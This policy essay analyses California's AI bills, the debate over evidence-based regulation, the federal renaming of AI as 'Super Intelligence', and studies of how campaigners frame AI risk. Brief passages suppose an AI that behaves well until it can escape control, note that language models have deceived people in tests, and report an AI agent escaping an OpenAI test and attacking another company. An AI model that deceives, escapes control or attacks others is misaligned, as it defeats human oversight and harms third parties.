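SB 53 still uses computing power to decide which models count, so part of Newsom's objection to the first bill also applies to the law he signed. The experts had thought computing power was a useful measure if combined with others, and SB 53 adds a revenue test. A crude threshold also does less damage in a law that mostly requires disclosure. If the threshold captures a harmless model, the company has to publish some documents but doesn't have to pay for an audit.

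In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), the three leaders of the report say the law moves towards the report's principle of "trust but verify". The report gave Newsom a respectable reason to change course, and the law resembles its recommendations. But we can't tell from the evidence whether he would have vetoed SB 53 without the report. SB 53 required less of companies than the earlier bill, and Newsom also cited the continued lack of a comparable federal law as a reason for signing.

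### Did science prolong the dispute?

In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argues that more research can prolong a political dispute because it gives each side more facts and experts to cite. This can happen even when no scientist lies or makes a mistake. For example, an ecologist studies how a change spreads through a complex system, while a plant geneticist studies how to alter one plant precisely. Both may be right about genetically modified crops and still give a regulator opposite impressions.

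Sarewitz concludes that people often argue about science when they really disagree about values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of cheaper food. He recommends arguing about the values openly and making a political decision first. Research can then help people carry out the decision and check whether it is working.

SB 1047 fits the first part of his thesis well. Each side had eminent scientists and research to cite, and neither persuaded the other. It fits his explanation less well, because the scientists weren't divided by discipline. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research. They disagreed about where that research was leading and how the bill would affect it. Training neural networks gives a scientist some insight into the first question but much less into the second, which also requires knowledge of law and economics.

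The dispute over the bill lasted a year after Newsom asked for more science. That isn't enough to show that science prolonged it, because industry opposition could have delayed a law on its own. The dispute ended because legislators dropped the most contested requirements and kept ones that people with very different estimates of the risk could support, not because experts found out how likely a catastrophe was. A company that dismisses the risk of catastrophe can publish a safety plan at little cost, and someone who fears extinction will welcome the plan. This compromise is close to Sarewitz's remedy, except that a scientific report helped produce it.

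Research sometimes narrows a dispute. Work on the ozone layer in the 1970s and 1980s helped governments agree to limit the chemicals that were destroying it. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes, so they stood to lose less money by accepting the science. Few people propose a substitute for advanced AI that would make its developers indifferent to restrictions, so better evidence alone may not have the same effect.

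### Waiting for evidence

"Evidence-based AI policy" is hard to oppose, and people use the phrase to support different rules about when to act. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should base policy on scientific understanding instead of hype, and design policy to produce the evidence they lack. The co-authors include Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, as well as Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI will change society slowly. The group wants governments to encourage companies to test models before release and reveal more about their safety practices. It also wants better monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

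Governments need reporting rules because AI companies control access to their models and know how people use them, but have little commercial reason to publish results that would frighten customers. If a government requires incident reports, it can find out whether failures are getting more serious, when it may otherwise hear only about the ones that newspapers cover.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept all this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), but warn that a high standard of proof favours delay. Their historical examples are tobacco and fossil fuels, whose producers called for more research long after they had reason to worry. Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can count the errors of a face-recognition system, but they have much less to measure in a gradual concentration of power or an unprecedented loss of control.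 A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect harms that are hard to study, even if they are worse.

Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study risks. They don't conclude that governments should act on any alarming theory, and many of their goals are close to what Bommasani and colleagues want. The main difference is that Bommasani and colleagues worry more about policy that follows hype, while Casper and colleagues worry more about waiting for proof that may come too late.

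Caution about regulating is reasonable because a rule based on a guess can burden the wrong companies, and officials may keep it after the evidence has changed. But declining to regulate also relies on uncertain predictions, either that companies will manage the risks or that there will be time to correct mistakes. Someone who asks for more evidence should therefore be able to name the result that would change their mind, which Newsom did not do in his veto message.

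Even good reporting rules work best for dangers that give warning, such as a series of small failures before a large one. If an AI system behaved well until it could escape control, years of reassuring reports would offer little protection. SB 53 doesn't resolve the disagreement about how to handle this possibility. People who think it is likely want restrictions before there is evidence of danger, while those who think it is unlikely see this as a demand for restrictions that no evidence could ever challenge.

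### A distraction or a panic?

Some critics think warnings about extinction have made officials too lenient with AI companies, and others think they have made officials too strict. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who presents von der Leyen's 2023 speech as a success for the industry, takes the first view. He contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, talk up future dangers, which draws attention away from present ones and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

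The best evidence for this charge is that companies' actions often don't match their warnings. Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk signed the March 2023 call for a moratorium and that none of the executives who signed it stopped work. He also accuses Musk of promoting the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only on paper, to block California's plans for high-speed rail. But executives may keep building because they expect rivals to continue without them. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and pressed ahead than that they had a secret plan.

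The charge that AI companies spread fear of catastrophe to avoid regulation fits California poorly. There, that fear led to a bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Its co-sponsors included the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Newsom vetoed the bill but signed more than a dozen others on present harms, so attention to catastrophe did not prevent laws on other subjects. The opponents' calls for evidence also resemble the tobacco companies' tactic, which Kayser-Bril says the AI industry has abandoned.

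Evidence from Europe gives somewhat more support to the claim that talk of extinction distracts policymakers. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months after her speech about extinction. But the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected, and the French and German governments wanted lighter rules to protect their own AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi found no distraction among ordinary readers in their experiments, but they didn't study officials, so their results can't settle the question.

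Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the Commission has built hopeful speculation into its plans, for instance by writing that the next models should bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence. They also object to an "AI first" policy that asks organisations to consider AI in every strategic decision, and to a plan to triple Europe's data-centre capacity. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024.

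Not all of their figures support the argument that hype is costing taxpayers money. The Commission's own text-generation project is estimated to cost about €7 million over three years. The much larger sum they mention, almost €200 million, went to Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing between 2020 and 2024, before von der Leyen made her forecast. Officials may overestimate AI, but those contracts aren't evidence that they do.

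Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) make the opposite charge in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that AI can do real harm and that many critics are level-headed. But they complain that writers who use apocalyptic language frighten policymakers into "stringent rules that could chill or cancel beneficial innovation", and that news outlets compete to publish the most outlandish claims.

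Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite extreme proposals. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban, and Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, wanted an indefinite ban on AI. To show that these writers affected policy, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues would have to connect such proposals to rules that governments adopted. SB 1047 is the most promising example, since campaigners worried about extinction helped to sponsor it. Even that bill would have let companies train any model without permission, and it still failed. British ministers heard the warnings repeatedly but did not agree to ban superintelligence.

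Those who allege panic could still be right that it discouraged investment or led officials to draft laws they later dropped. They could also be proved right later if a frightening incident led a legislature to pass whatever bill was ready. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues have interests too, as do the companies that critics accuse of spreading fear. Barkley works for the Abundance Institute, which published the paper, and Thierer works for the R Street Institute, which signed the letter urging Newsom to veto SB 1047.

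Both charges assume that talk of extinction strongly influences officials. Researchers could test that by recording which risks legislators mention, which bills they introduce and which pass, before and after the warnings of spring 2023. If the distraction charge is right, work on present harms should slow in the legislatures that discuss extinction most. If the panic charge is right, those legislatures should pass unusually strict laws.

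### Putting the disagreement in writing

In December 2023, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told a US Senate forum that policymakers "are unable to know which group is right about the future". In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (2023), Omaar criticises the phrase "God-like AI" as a deliberately polarising religious metaphor and recalls fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Omaar doesn't conclude that officials should ignore the risks of AGI. The comparison is imperfect because physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying any planets, whereas AI researchers have no such record.

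Omaar doubted that an international panel modelled on the one for climate change would help, because research on AI safety was so new that the panel might produce a fragile consensus based on little evidence. Politicians might then fight over its findings. Omaar suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, which would agree on a definition of AGI, watch for signs of it and prepare a plan in case someone built it. People who disagree about whether AGI is coming could then agree on how to recognise it, although by the time they saw signs of it, it might be late to start preparing.

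The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, avoids part of Omaar's problem because its contributors don't have to reach a consensus. They assess the evidence on AI's abilities and risks and describe the main positions where experts disagree, but recommend no particular policy. The 2026 edition reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it would be. It also reports that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over and others expect lower employment and wages. It says AI progress could plausibly slow, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically through 2030.

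The International AI Safety Report describes policymakers' problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may be unprepared when a danger arrives. Bommasani and colleagues worry about the first risk and Casper and colleagues about the second, and the report leaves the choice to governments.

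Readers who are told that "some experts" think one thing and "others" another can't tell whether the field is evenly split or a few people disagree with everyone else, or which experts have the better argument. But a minister who quotes such a passage in full can't easily claim that science is on one side. Bengio's role as chair of the International AI Safety Report may worry people who disagree with his views on AI risk, though the advisers to the 2025 edition included Hinton as well as skeptics such as Narayanan.

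More than 30 countries nominated experts to advise on the report, and the organisers timed both editions to inform international summits on AI. Researchers at a 2025 conference hosted by Singapore used the first edition as the starting point for a list of research priorities. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second. Laws that governments have credited to the report are harder to find. The speakers in the two Westminster debates, held when only the first edition was available, did not cite it.

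## What happens when governments change the official words?

A government can change the words its officials use, even though it can't settle a dispute among experts. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation four months later. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

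The two institutes took on different work around the time they changed their names. But Trump's order renamed a technology without changing what any law covers.

### Dropping the word "safety"

Britain founded its institute in November 2023 to test the most advanced AI models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical weapons, attack computer networks or commit fraud. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study criminal uses of AI.

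Leaving out bias was a real change, because a year earlier the institute had published a test in which a language model recommended different careers to similar teenagers depending on their parents' wealth. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's worry about narrow definitions of AI safety applies here, since an institute that doesn't study discrimination has little reason to hire people who study it.

Much of the other work continued. The institute kept its initials, and Kyle said its work "won't change". In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which pays for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. By the textbook distinction, this is safety research, while "security" means protection against deliberate attacks, so someone going by the institute's new name might have expected such research to stop.

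Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the American institute's new name more combatively. On 3 June 2025 he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. But the institute had never had the power to regulate. It wrote voluntary guidance and tested models by agreement with their developers.

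Under its new name it still does both, within the same standards agency, and it still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign AI systems for hidden dangers and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives.

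The American institute's policy had begun to change before its name did. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March, WIRED reported that the institute's outside research partners had received new instructions to reduce "ideological bias", and that the instructions no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness". Dropping "safety" from the name may have made the change in policy harder to reverse, for instance by discouraging some researchers from applying for jobs, but the order of events isn't enough to show that it did.

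### "Super Intelligence"

Trump tried out the new name for AI in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the word "artificial" "makes intelligence fake", when "it's actually amazing". He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The poll had no option to keep "artificial", so the result doesn't show that even his followers wanted a change.

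Trump signed the executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), a week after the speech. Its main argument, quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), is that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop. According to an accompanying fact sheet, the old name wrongly implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

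This argument is somewhat persuasive for the most advanced systems, which have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But the order also applies the name to much simpler systems. It gives Super Intelligence the same definition that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code gives artificial intelligence. Chatbots and programs that recommend films both meet this definition, which covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment.

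The new terms apply to official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), an Inside the Suits page that tracks the order, quotes a provision under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". This leaves unclear how an official should handle a letter from a citizen who asks about AI.

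Laws keep the old wording, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. But the fact sheet called the Biden administration's AI policies "SI policies". A reader who knew only the research meaning of "super intelligence" might think that Biden had prepared for machines that surpass humanity.

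The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and to consider changing the existing definition of AI. No draft appears to have become public by 6 December, when Giella was still using the old definition to explain the term. Kratsios may have met the deadline anyway, because the order requires him only to send the draft to the president.

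### How quickly agencies switched

The order sets no date by which agencies must change their vocabulary, so a page that still uses "AI" may not break any rule. Inside the Suits repeatedly checked several government pages. On 2 October, the White House still promised on its home page to "Lead the World in AI", and AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October, the home page promise was to "Lead the World in SI". The title of AI.gov had changed to "SI.gov" and the site no longer used "AI", though the White House menu still had a link labelled "AI.Gov".

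Other agencies were less thorough. Giella found in December that officials had mostly complied, but some departments mixed the old and new terms. A State Department page described an agreement on supply chains as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names or descriptions. Some of these may be older uses that nobody has a duty to correct, such as the title a research team gave its own project.

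On 27 October Trump wrote that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" the old term, without explaining how a ban would differ from the order he had already signed. He has also called people who still use it "the enemy". His explanation of the new word has become a little more cautious. On 4 December he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

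### An accord on which AI?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, announced on the same day as the order, is a set of voluntary commitments by technology companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The vice president presented it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. Trump posted pages with his signature and those of six technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

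Under the order's definition, an accord on Super Intelligence can cover everything these companies sell, whereas under the research meaning, AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually everything, it would cover only systems they hope or fear to build. People inside the companies still use the research meaning. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The federal government now uses nearly the same word for the assistant on Meta's website, which Wang plainly wasn't describing.

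The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalized words. The two versions sound the same in speech, and writers already mix them in print. Giella's headline about the order uses one word. The summary above privacy lawyer Dickey's analysis *AI by any other name?* does too, though the article itself mostly uses two.

### One sentence, two meanings

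"Governments should prohibit superintelligence" was a fairly clear demand when only researchers and campaigners used the word. The sentence now has two possible meanings, one of them absurd. Other ordinary sentences about AI have the same problem.

| Sentence | In the research meaning | In the federal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Governments should prohibit superintelligence." | Nobody may build a system that surpasses people at virtually everything. Chatbots stay legal. | Chatbots, spam filters and film recommendations all become illegal. |
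| "America must win the superintelligence race." | America should be first to build the system that some experts want to prohibit. | America should lead the world in AI of every kind. |
| "Superintelligence could end humanity." | A hypothetical future system could be too powerful to control. | AI could end humanity, and a listener may picture the assistant on a phone. |
| "This agency uses superintelligence to answer letters." | The agency has made an astonishing and probably alarming breakthrough. | The agency has a chatbot. |

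Within two days in September 2026, US politicians described superintelligence both as the goal of a race with China and as a technology to ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Trump switching from "SI" to "superintelligence" in a remark about the race: "whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins". The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence, which they defined as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity.

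That definition differs from both meanings in the table. Because it uses the word "or", the ban could cover a system that can design a deadly virus but can't write a decent novel. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Language models have already deceived people in tests, so this part might affect existing products, depending on how the final text defines deception. Advanced AI development would also pause until a new federal department had written safety rules. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

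If the bill became law, courts would apply its definition of the term, whatever the president called AI. But voters are more likely to hear the term than to read the definition. An opponent could tell them that Sanders wants to ban "SI, the technology that reads your mammogram", and each half of that claim would be true under a different meaning of SI. The same confusion could hurt supporters of the order. Trump wrote on 6 November, "I am 100% in favor of Super Intelligence". This is an ordinary endorsement of the AI industry under the federal meaning, but under the research meaning it endorses building something that many of the industry's leaders have called dangerous.

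Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has said that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for advanced language models that were close to superintelligence or had reached it. This would restore most of the old distinction, but Congress and the executive branch would then use the term to mean different things.

### When a definition triggers duties

The term "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act works very differently from "Super Intelligence". The Act defines it as a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU's market. That effect must result from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale.

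People could disagree about what counts as a significant impact, so the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. A developer that reaches this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model doesn't present systemic risks. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

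Developers would owe the same duties if European officials started calling systemic risk something else in their speeches, but some would escape those duties if legislators raised the threshold to 10²⁶ operations, even if the term stayed the same. Trump's order resembles the change in speeches. Kratsios's drafting task could change what the law covers, because Congress might define Super Intelligence more narrowly or broadly than AI is defined now. Wiley Rein expects the proposal to affect the laws that authorise federal AI research and the government's work on technical standards. Under a narrower definition, a programme that now covers all AI might cover only the most advanced systems.

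A legal definition settles what a term means only in that particular law. Bankers used "systemic risk" to mean the danger that one bank's failure would bring down others long before the term appeared in AI law, and they still do. California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" partly as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Many researchers would set a far higher threshold for a catastrophe. Still, a Californian developer can tell from the law what its safety plan must address, and someone who thinks the threshold is too low can campaign for a specific change.

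### Has the new name changed anyone's mind?

Almost all the documented effects of the name "Super Intelligence" are on vocabulary. The agencies adopted it on their websites, and a few business leaders adopted it voluntarily. Michael Dell, who runs the computer company Dell, used it in the heading of a product announcement the day after the order. Elon Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", meaning "formerly known as AI". But on 30 September Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever name Washington gives the technology.

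The public doesn't seem to have switched either. Charles's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* (2026) reports that the CNN analyst Harry Enten found Americans in every state still searched more for "artificial intelligence" than for "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) adds that he used Google searches from the previous month. This result isn't surprising, since the new name was two months old and people had used the old one for 70 years. Search counts also don't measure what people think of the new term, since a person may search for it to find out why the president is using it.

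Lawyers predict that the new name will cause practical problems. Dickey expects organisations to meet "SI" in federal documents while their contracts, internal policies and supplier questionnaires still use "AI", so they would have to work out when the two terms cover the same systems. Wiley Rein similarly warns that federal language could diverge from international standards and state laws. Both made these predictions within days of the order, and neither could yet point to a company that had broken a contract or misread a rule because of the new name.

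No published poll or experiment appears to have tested whether calling AI "Super Intelligence" changes how dangerous people think it is. Hou and colleagues found that human-like verbs make little difference, which is a reason to expect a small effect. But "super" describes how capable the technology is more directly than "thinks" or "processes" does. It could make AI sound more impressive or more frightening, or it could sound ridiculous to people who have just seen a chatbot make a simple mistake.

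The old name wasn't precise either. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter secondraven, describes an attempt to explain why two 2025 polls disagreed. Ipsos had found Americans almost evenly split over whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew had found far more of them concerned than excited. The newsletter's researchers repeated one of the polls with 500 American adults and used AI-assisted interviews to ask what respondents had been thinking about when they answered. They had different kinds of AI in mind. The study predates the order, so it can't show whether the name "Super Intelligence" has made the confusion worse.

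Researchers could test whether people understand the two terms differently by asking a random half of a sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "super intelligence", then asking everyone which systems they had pictured. This is more urgent for pollsters who track support for banning superintelligence, because a fall in support in 2027 could mean either that Americans have become less worried or that they have started to think the question is about chatbots.

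The sample would also need many Republicans and Democrats, because the name may be becoming a cue from political leaders. Trump treats people who say "AI" as opponents, and a Democratic governor has ordered his state to keep saying it. If voters follow them, a Republican and a Democrat could react differently to the same warning about "super intelligence" because of who they think chose the words. This is still only a prediction, but a poll that varied the name could test it.

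## Can campaigners do better by choosing their words?

Campaigners can choose which danger to mention first, even though they can't make other people adopt their vocabulary. Some advise starting with harms that people already recognise, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children. Others think that anyone who fears extinction should say so from the start. This is mostly a choice of content, because a leaflet about jobs makes different claims from one about extinction. In experiments, content has affected opinions more than wording has.

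### The case for familiar harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. They take the danger seriously and want laws to reduce it, but they think politicians act on problems that voters rank highly. In their surveys, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

They blame three mental habits. People avoid reminders of their own death, and cling to their existing beliefs when reminded of it. They underestimate compounding growth, so a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development seems far-fetched. They also pay less attention to things they can't relate to their own lives. For example, a parent can much more easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot than an AI takeover.

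Google searches fit this account. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the CAIS statement appeared in May 2023, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, along with searches about AI and suicide, after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old Californian. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches jump with the news and may not predict lasting action.

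The psychological explanation is less secure because its proponents have no direct experimental evidence that these habits affect warnings about AI. They also have to explain *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that forcefully reminded viewers of death and still raised public concern. They answer that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but it suggests that the main obstacle is the danger's unfamiliarity, which can change.

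Trippenbach and colleagues argue that laws against familiar harms can also reduce catastrophic risks. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead a government to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help it deal with more dangerous systems. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda. They concede that the anger might produce only age limits and content warnings.

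Some campaigners emphasise everyday harms for their own sake. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* includes a call to present AI as an issue "affecting people's material lives". Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-director, argues there that putting AI everywhere gives technology companies new kinds of power. She sees these harms as the reason to campaign, while Trippenbach and colleagues emphasise them partly to prevent something worse.

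### Picking the best and worst of four messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. To find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, they asked each person 15 questions. For each question, the person chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

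A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once, with these invented results:

| Message about | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 15 | +0.25 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
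| Weapons | 20 | 25 | −0.05 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

The scores add up to zero because every question produces one best and one worst choice. A low score therefore shows only that people preferred the other messages. The table would look the same whether all four messages made people want to protest or none did. But the method does prevent people from calling every message excellent, as they often do when they rate messages one at a time.

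In the real test, the jobs theme had the highest average score. The children theme also did well and had the most consistent results across the three messages. Weapons did modestly well, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the paper's breakdown it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a subject. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which was about zero without it. A different set of messages about extinction might have done better or worse.

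The test measured which messages people say would move them to act, not whether they believed the messages, whether the messages were accurate, or whether anyone later signed a petition. The focus groups give a reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

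Averages can also mislead a campaign that needs activists more than mild approval. In the invented example, extinction ranks last, but ten people in a hundred still find it the most motivating message. If those ten would volunteer every weekend, they might help the campaign more than forty people who would sign one petition about jobs.

The paper's four authors all work for organisations with an interest in public campaigns on AI. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which looks for audiences likely to take action over AI, and the others are at the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They know how campaigns work, but they have a professional stake in finding that a well-designed one can succeed.

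### What people say and what they do

A climate experiment shows that people can be bad at predicting what will motivate them. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the campaign group Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial involving more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages that told people what to do got more engagement, as did pictures of local floods, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026).

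The success of urgent language is encouraging for blunt AI campaigners, and the success of messages about local floods supports the advice to show people a harm they recognise. Engagement on Facebook does not amount to changing a law, but it does show people acting on a message, whereas the AI message test recorded only what they said.

Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, organised a British trial of messages about AI that included a real action. Its plan, in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was to tell different people about different harms, then measure their intentions and real steps such as signing a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, reports results from 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and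 human extinction 14.

Extinction did poorly in both countries, which strengthens the case against leading with it. But jobs, which did best in the American test, did much less well in Britain, and the American test had no environmental theme. Campaigners can't assume that any familiar harm will work. The British index appears to compare harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't report how many had read about each harm.

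The post also compares a PauseAI protest in London, which drew about 300 people in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair because travelling to a march takes much more effort than signing a petition. ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction, reports that it has helped Americans send more than 195,000 messages asking elected officials to prohibit superintelligence. This isn't a count of supporters, since one person can send several messages, but it does show that some people will act on a warning about extinction when acting is easy.

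### Making a severe danger believable

Campaigners can talk about both familiar and severe harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that moves from familiar harms to severe ones. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious ran two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

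The script began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation. In July, it supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found those warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

Before the August round, more details emerged about the AI agent that had escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked another company. Engagious dropped the three executives and gave participants a simple account of the incident instead. Most hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that what had seemed like conjecture in July "became reality" in August, and both conservatives and liberals now found catastrophic risks more plausible.

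Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't persuaded participants who used AI, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes could have contributed to the warmer response, as could news that broke between the rounds or differences between the participants. Engagious gives no participant numbers, but focus groups are normally small, so these results are better for suggesting what to test than for estimating how many voters a script would persuade.

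The explanation still makes sense. Listeners have to trust an executive's judgement to accept his forecast, and many people suspect that executives exaggerate what their products can do. They need less trust to accept an incident because it has already happened. An incident can still mislead them, since an escape from a test doesn't show that a system could kill everyone. An honest campaigner has to explain why the escape makes that outcome more likely.

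In the July round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing, incident reports and a way to shut systems down in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that governments would enforce them. If voters in general respond the same way, a campaign for these policies may not need to convince anyone of the risk of extinction.

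### The case for saying "extinction"

The communications strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) aims to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI expects political bargaining to reduce most proposals to ineffective compromises, and thinks lawmakers will pass strong enough laws only if they are convinced that the alternative is everyone's death.

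MIRI gives two further reasons for speaking bluntly. It reports that many people at other organisations privately agree with it but give the public a "watered-down version", which leaves room for someone to state the full view. It also thinks audiences are tired of political performance and can tell when someone is manipulating them. MIRI accepts that officials may stop inviting it to meetings, but expects to keep a reputation for honesty that will be more valuable later. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, by a member of its staff, describes the aim as getting MIRI's words "to be understood to mean what they say".

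ControlAI takes a similar approach. Its own report on 2025 describes telling lawmakers about the danger "without mincing words", and it doesn't support policies that fail to address extinction risk. Its success with British lawmakers shows that blunt language doesn't always put politicians off, but a milder message might have worked as well or better.

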